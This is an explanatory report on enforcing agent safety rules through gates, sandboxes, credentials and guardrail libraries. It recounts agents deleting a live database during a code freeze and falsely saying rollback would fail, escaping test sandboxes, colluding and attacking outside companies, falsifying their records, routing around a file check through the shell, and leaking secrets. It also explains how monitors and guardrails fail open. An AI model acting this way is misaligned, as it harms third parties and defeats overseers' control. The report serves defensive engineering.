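# Enforcing safety rules in AI agent scaffolds and guardrail libraries

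## What separates encouraging a rule from enforcing it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, for example to send an e-mail, run a command on a computer or refund a customer. Organisations that deploy agents usually write a policy for them, a set of rules that fixes which actions the agent may take and under what conditions. Some software mechanisms only make a violation of these rules less likely, while others stop the forbidden action from taking effect whatever the model decides. The field's vocabulary blurs this difference. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that two products can both claim a "control layer" while granting an agent very different authority. Telling the two kinds of mechanism apart requires some knowledge of how an agent acts.

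### From the model's output to an action

A language model by itself produces only text. The software around it gives the model its context, carries out its tool calls and tracks the task's progress. Developers call this software a scaffold or a harness, the term Gertler and colleagues use. Suppose a shop's support agent has one tool for looking up orders and another for issuing refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the $180 back.

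1. The scaffold assembles the model's input: the shop's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the refund tool and gives an order number and the amount, 180.
3. The scaffold parses the request and applies whatever permission rules it has.
4. The scaffold runs the tool, which contacts the payment service and presents a credential, the secret key by which the service recognises the shop.
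5. The result, a confirmation or an error, goes into the model's input, and the loop starts again until the model answers with plain text or the scaffold reaches its limit on steps.

The model's part in the refund ends with step 2. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) assigns step 3 to a separate layer that determines when a proposed action may become an external one.

A rule can be applied at any of these steps. Written instructions act at step 1, and training the model affects step 2. At step 3 the scaffold can run a gate, a check that allows, blocks or changes a proposed action before it takes effect. Developers often use ready-made gates from a guardrail library, which is reusable code that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. At step 4 the tool's own code or the payment service can refuse the action. If the agent runs commands, the operating system can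 also confine everything it runs to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited files, programs and network access. By step 5 the money has gone, so the shop can only detect the violation and ask for the money back.

Gates and sandboxes do not replace each other. Gertler and colleagues treat them as separate components because a process inside an intact sandbox can still delete files in its workspace without authorisation, and an approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped.

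### Supporting and enforcing mechanisms

A rule written in the model's instructions is a supporting mechanism, which makes a violation less likely but still possible. An enforcing mechanism stops a violating action from taking effect whatever the model decides, for the rules and routes it covers. Anthropic makes this distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The program, not the model, applies the permission rules. It can remove a forbidden tool from the model's context, or leave the tool visible and block only certain calls, such as the command that deletes files. Instructions in the prompt "shape what Claude tries to do" but don't change what the program allows. A slide from a course at UT Austin describes a boundary as limits that hold "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

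The distinction is older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial whose principles security engineers still cite, defines protection to exclude features that only prevent mistakes. Many commercial systems of the time had plenty of these features but no way to stop a determined user, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it wrong to claim that such systems provided any security.

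Checks can also be symbolic or model-based. A symbolic check uses ordinary code or logic, such as testing whether an amount is greater than 50, and always returns the same result for the same input. A model-based check uses a classifier or a second language model to make a judgement, and it has an error rate. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) argues that a business that cannot tolerate a single leaked database needs symbolic checks wherever they apply. A model-based check makes a bad action less likely but cannot rule it out, because nobody can reason formally about the check's behaviour.

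### Five questions about a check

The standard test for an enforcing mechanism comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might be hostile and able to run their own programs. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. It must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can also nullify it. It must run on every reference, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can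 know that it works in all cases.

Anderson's example of a failure is the HIS 635, a machine whose hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. For input and output, though, the program called the operating system, which worked on the user's behalf mostly with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

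In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every access to every object be checked. They extend it to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and they are skeptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed. A scaffold has this fault if it lets an approval given on Monday cover a refund on Tuesday. Their principle of least privilege reduces the problem by giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires. For example, an airline's human reservation agent needs to book and cancel for passengers whose names he can supply, but he does not need to print the passenger list, so the airline may withhold that power.

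Agents also make the timing of a check a pressing question. In the hardware that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, the check sat in the path to memory, so it always finished before the access. A check on an agent may be a call to another language model that takes seconds, and a developer who wants fast replies may let it run at the same time as the action. If the check rejects the action after it has happened, the system can still end the conversation, but it can't undo something like a sent e-mail.

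Enforcement also depends on what happens when the check itself crashes, times out or returns something unreadable. The check is fail-open if the action then goes ahead and fail-closed if the scaffold refuses it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is to grant access only with explicit permission. A check built this way tends to refuse actions when it is faulty, and people soon notice. If a check instead looks for reasons to refuse, a fault tends to let actions through, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

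### A refund rule in four places

Hong and colleagues give "refunds above $50 require approval" as an example of a business constraint. Either an attacker or an honest mistake can break it. The shop with the broken lamp could put this rule in any of four places.

The easiest approach is to write the rule into the model's instructions, and a good model will usually follow it. If the model overlooks the rule, or the customer persuades the model to ignore it, the call for $180 still goes to the payment service. Another danger is prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text in a document, web page or tool result for an instruction. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied Anderson's requirements to a range of agent defences and concluded that rules in the prompt meet none of them. The model may not follow the rule, injected text arrives through the same input and can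 override it, and nobody can inspect a neural network to determine the rule's effect.

The scaffold could instead hold each refund call while a second model reads the conversation and decides whether someone with authority has approved it. If the second model rejects the call, the refund is blocked. But it could wrongly approve a refund, because it also reads the customer's claim that the manager agreed yesterday. Li and colleagues tested two products of this kind, the permission monitor in Claude Code and the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Both read the text of the action, which the agent wrote, and the Codex reviewer also reads the agent's justification for it. When Li and colleagues fed them five kinds of broken reply, from malformed text to a dropped connection, both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. Li and colleagues did not try to trick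 either monitor into approving something harmful, so their results don't show how hard that would be.

A condition in the refund tool's code takes the decision away from the model. If the amount is above 50, the code looks for an approval and returns an error if it finds none. The approval has to come from a record that only staff can write. If the model fills in an "approved" field itself, the rule still depends on the model's compliance, as it did in the prompt. The code should also pay only if an approval exists, rather than refuse only if a not-approved flag exists. Both tests give the same result when the lookup works, but if a fault makes it come back empty, the first refuses the refund and the second pays it.

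Finally, if the payment service supports it, the shop could give the agent's software a key that cannot issue refunds above $50 and keep the stronger key for staff. This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call a capability, an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to something. The payment service then enforces the limit on every request made with this key, including requests from a script the agent wrote for itself. The agent could still get around the limit if it found a stronger key. Li and colleagues found that under Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, a process can read the environment variables of the same user's other processes, where developers often store keys. When they asked for such a secret, the agent in Codex CLI printed it in all five runs and the one in Claude Code in four of five.

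| | Sentence in the prompt | Model-based check | Condition in the refund tool | Limited credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does every refund pass it? | No, nothing stands in the way | Every call the scaffold sends to it | Every call to this tool | Every refund that uses this key |
| Can the agent alter it? | Injected text can override it | The agent writes part of its input | Not if tool and approval record are out of reach | Not unless a stronger key is within reach |
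| Can someone verify it? | No | No, only estimate its error rate | Yes, it is a few lines of code | The limit is easy to test; the service's code takes trust |
| Does it finish before the money moves? | There is no check to finish | Only if the scaffold waits | Yes | Yes |
| What happens if it fails? | The refund goes out | Depends on the scaffold | Refusal, if the code demands positive permission | Refusal, since an invalid key issues nothing |

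The tool's condition and the limited credential are enforcement mechanisms. The model-based check is harder to classify. If the scaffold waits for the check and fails closed, it enforces the rule that no refund goes out without the second model's approval, but it only supports the rule the shop wrote.

### Enforced for which rule, and on which routes

The tool's code may also fail to enforce the intended rule, because it only compares each refund with $50. An agent that issues four refunds of $45 for the same lamp pays back the whole $180 without triggering the condition, and the limited key has the same flaw. If the shop meant $50 per order, someone has to write that down and make the tool add up earlier refunds first. Many rules are never made that precise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 85% of them contain no requirement precise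 enough to verify; some tell the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Even a precise rule may be impossible for any gate to decide at the moment of the action, and this limit has its own formal theory.

Enforcing a rule also requires covering every route to the action it forbids. Guidance on Claude Code from the University of Vermont describes two routes to a user's files, the built-in file tools and the shell with all the programs it can start, and warns that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Li and colleagues observed this gap in Gemini CLI. Its file tool blocks writes outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approvals. In all five runs with a real model, the agent still wrote the file outside the folder through the shell, and in four of them the file tool had blocked the write first. The file tool's check worked, much as the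 memory confinement on the HIS 635 did, but it did not cover the shell.

Approval also relies on safeguards outside the check. Anderson stated that a reference monitor depends on reliable identification of every user and adequate protection of the machine and its connections. If a customer can log in as the manager, the approval record can't be trusted, even if the code that reads it is correct.

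### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Several later studies of these mechanisms use the same family of simulated customer-service tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules. For example, they return an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as text. The airline's baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

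An agent passes a task if the final database matches the single correct outcome and its messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this test can miss a violation. For example, the policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that returns the right item without asking still passes. Safe success is a stricter standard that requires the agent to reach the correct result without breaking any rule along the way.

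τ-bench introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. With c successes in n recorded attempts, the estimate for one task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, and the score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task has a pass^8 of about 43%, so even an agent that usually succeeds is likely to fail at least once over many customers.

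*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shop and airline from the earlier benchmark and adds a telephone company, with 114 tasks sampled from 2,285 that a program generated. The simulated customer now has tools too, such as a phone's airplane-mode switch, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. A gate on the agent's tools cannot control that switch. Barres lists a third version, τ³-bench, released in March 2026 with a knowledge-retrieval domain, tests of voice agents and corrected tasks.

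### What supporting mechanisms are still good for

Hong and colleagues ran agents on τ²-bench and found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that violated a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. Both models are old by now and newer ones may well do better, but even on these figures, a stronger model makes a rule that exists only in the prompt much more effective. Some rules have to stay in the prompt, because code could enforce only 74% of the requirements that Hong and colleagues examined in three benchmarks. The remaining quarter or so depend on somebody's judgement, usually the model's.

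The rule is worth keeping in the prompt even when a gate enforces it. An agent with the $50 limit in its instructions can tell the customer at the outset that a manager has to approve the refund for the lamp. Without that instruction, the agent may promise the $180, get an error from the tool and have to take the promise back.

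## Three incidents in which a stated limit did not hold

In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. In 2026 OpenAI and Google each disclosed that models undergoing security tests had got into the systems of outside companies. The limit stated to the Replit agent was a sentence in a conversation, while the limits stated in the two security tests depended on how engineers had set up a network.

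### Replit's code freeze

Replit's agent builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, used it to build an application in July 2025 and posted about the work as he went. He told the agent that he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the production database, which held live records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

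The freeze existed only as text in the model's context. No gate checked the agent's commands against it, and the agent could write to the live database during development work. Lemkin complained publicly that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied that such a deletion should never be possible. As the main change, he announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. If the agent's workspace holds no credential for the live database, any destructive command the agent issues can affect only the development copy. The limited key in the refund example works the same way. Masad also pointed to Replit's one-click restore and promised a planning and chat mode that would not change the code.

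The separation enforces a narrower rule than the one Lemkin stated. It protects live records from an agent working in development, but the agent can still rewrite the application during a freeze, and a harmful change may still reach production when the user publishes it. A planning mode comes closer to a real freeze if the scaffold removes the editing tools while the mode is on. If the mode only adds an instruction not to edit, the user is again relying on the model to follow it. The restore button helps only after data has been lost, and only if a backup contains that data.

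### OpenAI's isolated test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It ran the test mainly on a research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI put the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and meant them to work separately. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated with one another, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

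Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The figures are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

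The weak point was a shared package service, an internal store from which the sandboxes fetched software. The network rules kept a sandbox off the internet but let it reach this service, which had its own internet connection. The limit therefore depended on the service's third-party code, which turned out to have previously unknown flaws. In Anderson's terms, the service had become part of the security apparatus. It separated the agents from one another even less effectively. METR notes that it did not isolate its users' activity, and according to OpenAI's technical report, many workloads shared a single credential for it.

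People could have stopped the tests earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the package service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had internet access again. The alert that led to a shutdown came on 19 July, after the intrusion at Hugging Face.

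OpenAI had also left out most of the safeguards that its customers' agents run with. It left out the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work because the test was supposed to measure what a model can do without them. It also did not run monitors that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, although these need not affect the score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI refined its monitoring techniques for the investigation with hindsight.

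OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the production scaffold and system prompt could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. But these supporting mechanisms still leave the action possible. METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which passed what they found to others, so even a much lower rate might not have been low enough to prevent the incident.

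Some agents refused to take part. Others noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on anyway. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over an unauthorised action, then proceeded because it mistook another agent's go-ahead for authorisation. An "approved" field that the model fills in itself, as in the refund example, has the same defect, since the approval again comes from a model.

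The agents also tried to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they succeeded in some places, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Both can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, and they must be separate for a monitor to be useful against this kind of falsification.

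On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and it later removed the package service from this research environment. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, with network controls at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to keep a workload from altering its own network boundary. OpenAI assumes that any single layer may fail, so it relies on several independent layers rather than the one monitor, small enough to verify, that Anderson wanted. This works only if no single flaw defeats all of them, so OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to test the isolation regularly.

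OpenAI also changed the default for its staff. It now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new procedure makes the human check fail-closed, but only if people follow it. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

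### The Gemini test

Google's incident happened in May 2026, before OpenAI's, but became public only in September. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for AI developers, was running an exercise in which Gemini had to steal information from a fictional company. *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the model entered the protected systems of three real companies instead.

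TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* presents the incident as an escape past the test's safeguards. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which names none of its customers, Irregular instead reports that a few interactions with its test environments had internet access by mistake. In the one scenario it focuses on, the invented company's name happened to match a real domain. The models had the simulated target's internal addresses, but in a handful of runs they went after the real domain. If Irregular is right, the boundary that should have confined these models was not in force, so they did not have to break out of anything.

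A network rule that allowed connections only to those internal addresses would have kept the models inside the simulation, regardless of what they inferred about the target. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Testers can still limit that access to a list of permitted destinations, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic.

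Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini thought the websites were part of the test and that it stopped in all three instances. RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* reports that it stopped before doing anything further with its access, and that Google does not regard the episode as misalignment, meaning a model acting against what people want. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing the incident late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly. Either way, the model's own behaviour limited the damage, but some of the models in Irregular's account went on to extract credentials and get into a production database.

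Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and notified the affected parties. It is expanding manual review of what models do and wants to recheck invented names before each run, since people register new domains all the time. Checking names makes collisions rarer but doesn't confine a model that has internet access. Irregular also promises a paper on best practice for internet access and new protocols to prevent set-up errors. The protocols matter more here, because the missing control was a setting that nobody had verified before the run.

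### Paused training, a subpoena and a planned EU investigation

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks for a reward, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to harden its research environments and test them against attack. On 26 August some research was resuming, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the incident, and of models derived from it.

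In August, Alabama and 14 other states sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its documents and to stop such tests until it could show that it controlled them. Then, on 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena against the company, accusing it of a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards. The investigation concerns the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state wants records of safety protocols, model behaviour and damages, among other things.

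Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026, or possibly January. Anthropic is involved because its Claude models had also got into real organisations' systems during tests in Irregular's environments. As of 4 December, the Commission had only requested information, and it received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. A fine could reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

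It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers these tests, since it exempts some research before a product reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, a sandbox failure could bring an agent's developer under the Act.

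### What developers say about their own safeguards

Some failures become known only when a researcher asks about them. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering. They held the interviews between February and May 2026, for 60 to 75 minutes each, then surveyed 80 other builders, who rated the findings. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, so the interviews provide little evidence about small firms.

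Participants reported that teams sometimes avoided safeguards that might reduce an agent's performance, even when they recognised the risk. "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," one said. Another described a production agent that spent nearly an hour getting around a restriction on broadcasting messages. The same participant complained, in a different context, that engineering built to support weaker models became "shackles" once the models improved. Together, these two remarks suggest that a team removing workarounds for weak models may also remove gates that enforce rules, because the two can look much alike in a scaffold's code.

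A third interviewee described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents' contexts overflowed, their instructions dropped out, and they deleted the user's home directory. Even a model that reliably follows instructions cannot follow one that is no longer in its context. Replit's freeze could have been lost the same way in a long enough session, whereas a permission enforced by the operating system does not depend on the model's context.

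Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing high-risk limits below the prompt, by intercepting tool calls, restricting access, sandboxing and requiring explicit human authorisation. In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated this as effective, the third-highest figure among the twelve practices. The rating covers all four measures together, so it doesn't show which ones respondents considered effective. It is also a rating of opinion, and nobody measured how many violations the measures prevented.

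### How often such limits fail

Incident reports are written after a failure and usually omit the runs in which the limit held, so they cannot show how often a stated limit fails. The few available rates vary widely. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports three incidents across six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

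These rates measure different things. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers, and it stresses that no model escaped from a sandbox. Neither rate applies to a customer's agent with its ordinary safeguards switched on.

The count of failures is also unreliable. Google learned of the May incidents only in July, when Irregular reviewed its tests after the Hugging Face disclosure. An OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. For everyday coding agents, there is no total count of sessions and no duty to report failures. Lemkin's lost database became known because he was already posting about his project.

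## OpenAI's guardrail libraries and Microsoft's control specification

A developer who wants a gate in front of an agent's actions can use one from a guardrail library instead of building it. NVIDIA introduced one of the first such libraries, NeMo Guardrails, in 2023, when most products built on language models were still chatbots. Developers use it to attach checks, which NVIDIA calls rails, to different stages of a conversation. Arcjet, a company that sells its own security product, lists rails for input, dialog, retrieval, execution and output. Only the execution rails run before and after an action. The others check text, which suited chatbots because a bad answer is usually the worst thing a chatbot can produce.

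OpenAI released its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, in March 2025 with guardrails built in. In the programming blog post *11th March 2025*, Willison (2025) thought parts of the design looked like "trying to solve AI security problems with more AI". That is a fair description of many guardrails. For example, one in OpenAI's sample code asks a second agent whether a customer wants help with maths homework. But a guardrail can be any function, including a symbolic check. Another OpenAI sample rejects a tool call if its arguments contain "sk-", the prefix of OpenAI's secret keys.

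### Input, output and tool guardrails

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guide to the JavaScript version of the SDK, describes checks at three places. Two of these checks are the input guardrail, which examines the user's message, and the output guardrail, which examines the final answer. If either finds a violation, it sets off a tripwire, a true-or-false value that makes the SDK raise an error and halt the run. The developer's program catches the error and determines what the user sees.

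A tool guardrail belongs to one tool and runs before or after every call to it. Before the call, it can allow the action, reject it with a message to the model, or raise an error that ends the run. After the call, it can only replace the tool's result or end the run, because the action has already happened.

Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a workflow, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. Willison's post reproduces sample code in which a triage agent hands customers over to a billing agent or a refund agent. If the shop with the broken lamp attached its refund check to the refund agent as an input guardrail, the check would never run, because the triage agent came first. An output guardrail on the refund agent would run, but only after the refund had been paid.

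OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore tells developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. The shop would put a tool guardrail on its refund tool to compare the amount with $50 and check for an approval.

### Why a tool can run before the guardrail objects

By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent. Suppose a customer's message can trick the model into issuing a refund, and the shop's input guardrail can recognise the trick. The times below are invented, but the order of events follows from the two modes.

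| Time | Parallel mode (default) | Blocking mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The guardrail and the agent both start | The guardrail starts and the agent waits |
| 1 s | The model calls the refund tool | The guardrail is still working |
| 1.5 s | The payment service pays $180 | The guardrail is still working |
| 2 s | The guardrail trips and the SDK halts the run | The guardrail trips and the agent never starts |

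The developer's program receives the same error in both modes, so the two cases would look alike in a log that records only the error. Blocking mode delays the reply to an honest customer by two seconds.

OpenAI's JavaScript guide and a copy of its Python guide, *Guardrails*, both warn that the agent may have run tools by the time the guardrail trips. Developers can switch to blocking mode with a single setting, `runInParallel: false` in JavaScript or `run_in_parallel=False` in Python. OpenAI recommends blocking mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel mode when speed matters more than avoiding "speculative work". A refund isn't speculative work in this sense, because the shop can't simply discard it as it could a wasted model call.

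In 2025 the GitHub user adeelmc reported, in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, that version 0.1.0 of the Python SDK raised the right error but that OpenAI's traces still showed tool calls afterwards. The user had expected the run to stop at once and called the behaviour a bug with security implications.

The complaint goes slightly further than the documented risk because it concerns tools that run after the error as well as before it. Halting a run does not necessarily stop a tool that has already started. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* notes that since version 0.8.0 the SDK has run ordinary synchronous Python tools on separate worker threads. Python has no safe way to kill a thread, so such a tool can finish after the run has ended. Blocking mode avoids both problems because no tool starts until the guardrail has passed.

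OpenAI offers a blocking mode but has kept parallel mode as the default. The changelog lists no change to this default up to version 0.13.0, and Arcjet still found it in the documentation on 25 September 2026.

### Tools that the tool guardrails do not cover

A tool guardrail that runs before the call avoids the timing problem because the SDK waits for it, but it covers only some tools. The JavaScript and Python guides limit tool guardrails to functions that the developer defines through the SDK. Arcjet reads the September documentation as also covering some tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services.

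| What the agent uses | Does a tool guardrail run? |
|---|---|
| A function the developer wrote as a tool | Yes, if the developer attached one |
| A tool from a local MCP server | Yes, if the server's configuration includes one |
| Tools OpenAI hosts, such as web search, code interpreter and hosted MCP | No |
| Built-in tools for the shell, for controlling a computer and for editing files | No |
| A handoff to another agent | No |
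| Another agent wrapped as a tool | The SDK offers no direct way to attach one |

The Japanese edition of the guide, OpenAI's *ガードレール*, explains that the SDK presents handoffs to the model as something like functions but runs them through separate code that bypasses the tool guardrails.

The shell is the most serious omission. If the shell can access the payment key, the shop's agent can get around a guarded refund tool, as the agent in Gemini CLI got around its file tool. The SDK can also pause shell commands and some other calls for a person's approval, but developers must set that up separately. Arcjet's product has similar gaps on this SDK, and the company advises developers to keep authorization in the services that hosted tools call, as the limited payment key does.

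OpenAI also warns that applications built with the SDK do not inherit the automatic reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. That reviewer blocked every action when Li and colleagues fed it broken replies. A company building its own agent on the SDK has to write an equivalent check and decide what it should do when it malfunctions.

### When a failed check counts as a pass

Arcjet notes that, in the Agents SDK, the developer's guardrail code determines what happens during an outage. OpenAI's sample code shows how easily this goes wrong. In *Guardrails and human review*, the homework guardrail trips only if the second agent's answer equals "true", so the customer's message goes through if that agent returns no usable answer. The sample in the JavaScript guide has the same flaw and also reverses the condition, so it trips when the message is not about homework. A shop that copied this version would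 soon notice the reversal, because the guardrail would turn away ordinary customers. The missing-answer flaw would be harder to notice, because no customer would complain about a message going through.

OpenAI also publishes a separate package, OpenAI Guardrails. It replaces the software client that a program uses to call a model, and it includes ready-made checks for personal data, unsafe content and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, preflight checks run before the model call, input checks run alongside it, and output checks run on the model's response.

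If one of these checks fails to run, for example because its configuration names a nonexistent model, the package by default reports the tripwire as not triggered and continues. A developer has to set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to get an error instead. The TypeScript documentation gives the same default. A misspelled model name could therefore disable a jailbreak check on every request for months, and each result would look the same as the result for a harmless message.

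OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict setting "fail-secure". Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe" in nearly the opposite sense, so someone who knows the term from security engineering could assume that the default refuses.

The error setting applies only to broken checks. When a working check finds a violation, the package blocks by default. OpenAI's *Tripwires* shows that a developer can suppress the block for a single request and inspect the results by hand. The package also has a version for the Agents SDK that runs its prompt-injection check before and after each tool call. By default, a violation blocks the call or its result but lets the agent continue, so that it can explain the problem to the user. Letting the agent continue does not weaken the check, because the forbidden call still does not run. A second setting ends the run when a violation is found.

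### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026, with a working implementation. ACS is a module of the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft released two months earlier and which also covers identity, sandboxing and audit records. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that teams can install the toolkit's seven packages separately, so a team using the toolkit may have only some of its controls.

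Microsoft objects that guardrails like OpenAI's are tied to one framework. A company that uses three frameworks has to write the same rule three times, and its security team has no single place to read or change it. General policy engines such as Open Policy Agent, which uses rules written in the Rego language, give a definite answer to a structured query. But they don't represent an agent's loop, so someone has to decide when to query them and what data to send.

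ACS supplies those missing parts. It defines eight points at which a policy can intervene: when the agent starts up, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, when the final output is ready, and at shutdown. At each point, the program that runs the agent, which Microsoft calls the host, submits a snapshot of the situation. ACS turns the snapshot into a standard policy input with five parts:

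- the point in the loop where the check is happening
- the specific thing to judge, such as the arguments of a tool call
- the full snapshot, which may include the user's role, earlier tool calls and approvals
- annotations, meaning evidence from classifiers, data-loss scanners or language models
- the tool's name, clearance and security labels, if a tool is involved

The policy engine then returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. A policy can also require the host to redact something. ACS fails closed if the policy, the evidence or the verdict processing fails, so an error that OpenAI's package treats by default as "not triggered" leads to a refusal in ACS.

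Microsoft illustrates the specification with an e-mail agent that must not write to people outside the organisation. A configuration file, the manifest, attaches one Rego policy to the point before each tool call and lists the `send_email` tool with the clearance "internal". A forbidden message then goes through these steps:

1. The model produces a call to `send_email` with an outside address in the `to` field.
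2. Before running the tool, the host passes the call's name and arguments to ACS.
3. ACS reads the manifest, picks out the arguments as the thing to judge and adds the tool's clearance.
4. The Rego policy examines the recipient, finds that the address is external and returns "deny".
5. The host leaves the tool alone and can tell the model why.

What the model writes in the message body doesn't affect step 4, because the rule checks only the address. The same manifest works in Python and in Node, a system for running JavaScript, because both use the same core program. Microsoft's sample call has a single `to` field, so the rule would also have to check copy recipients if a tool accepted them.

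### What the host program still has to do

Microsoft's sample programs stop after step 4. They request a verdict and confirm that it equals "deny", but they contain no e-mail function to block. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the project's documentation, requires the host to enforce the verdict that ACS returns.

The host also has to submit each call to ACS. ACS fails closed if a check breaks, but a call that the host never submits produces no error, so ACS doesn't block it. Microsoft connects ACS to the points that each framework already exposes. On OpenAI's SDK, an ACS policy attached through tool guardrails would therefore miss the same calls that the guardrails miss, including shell calls.

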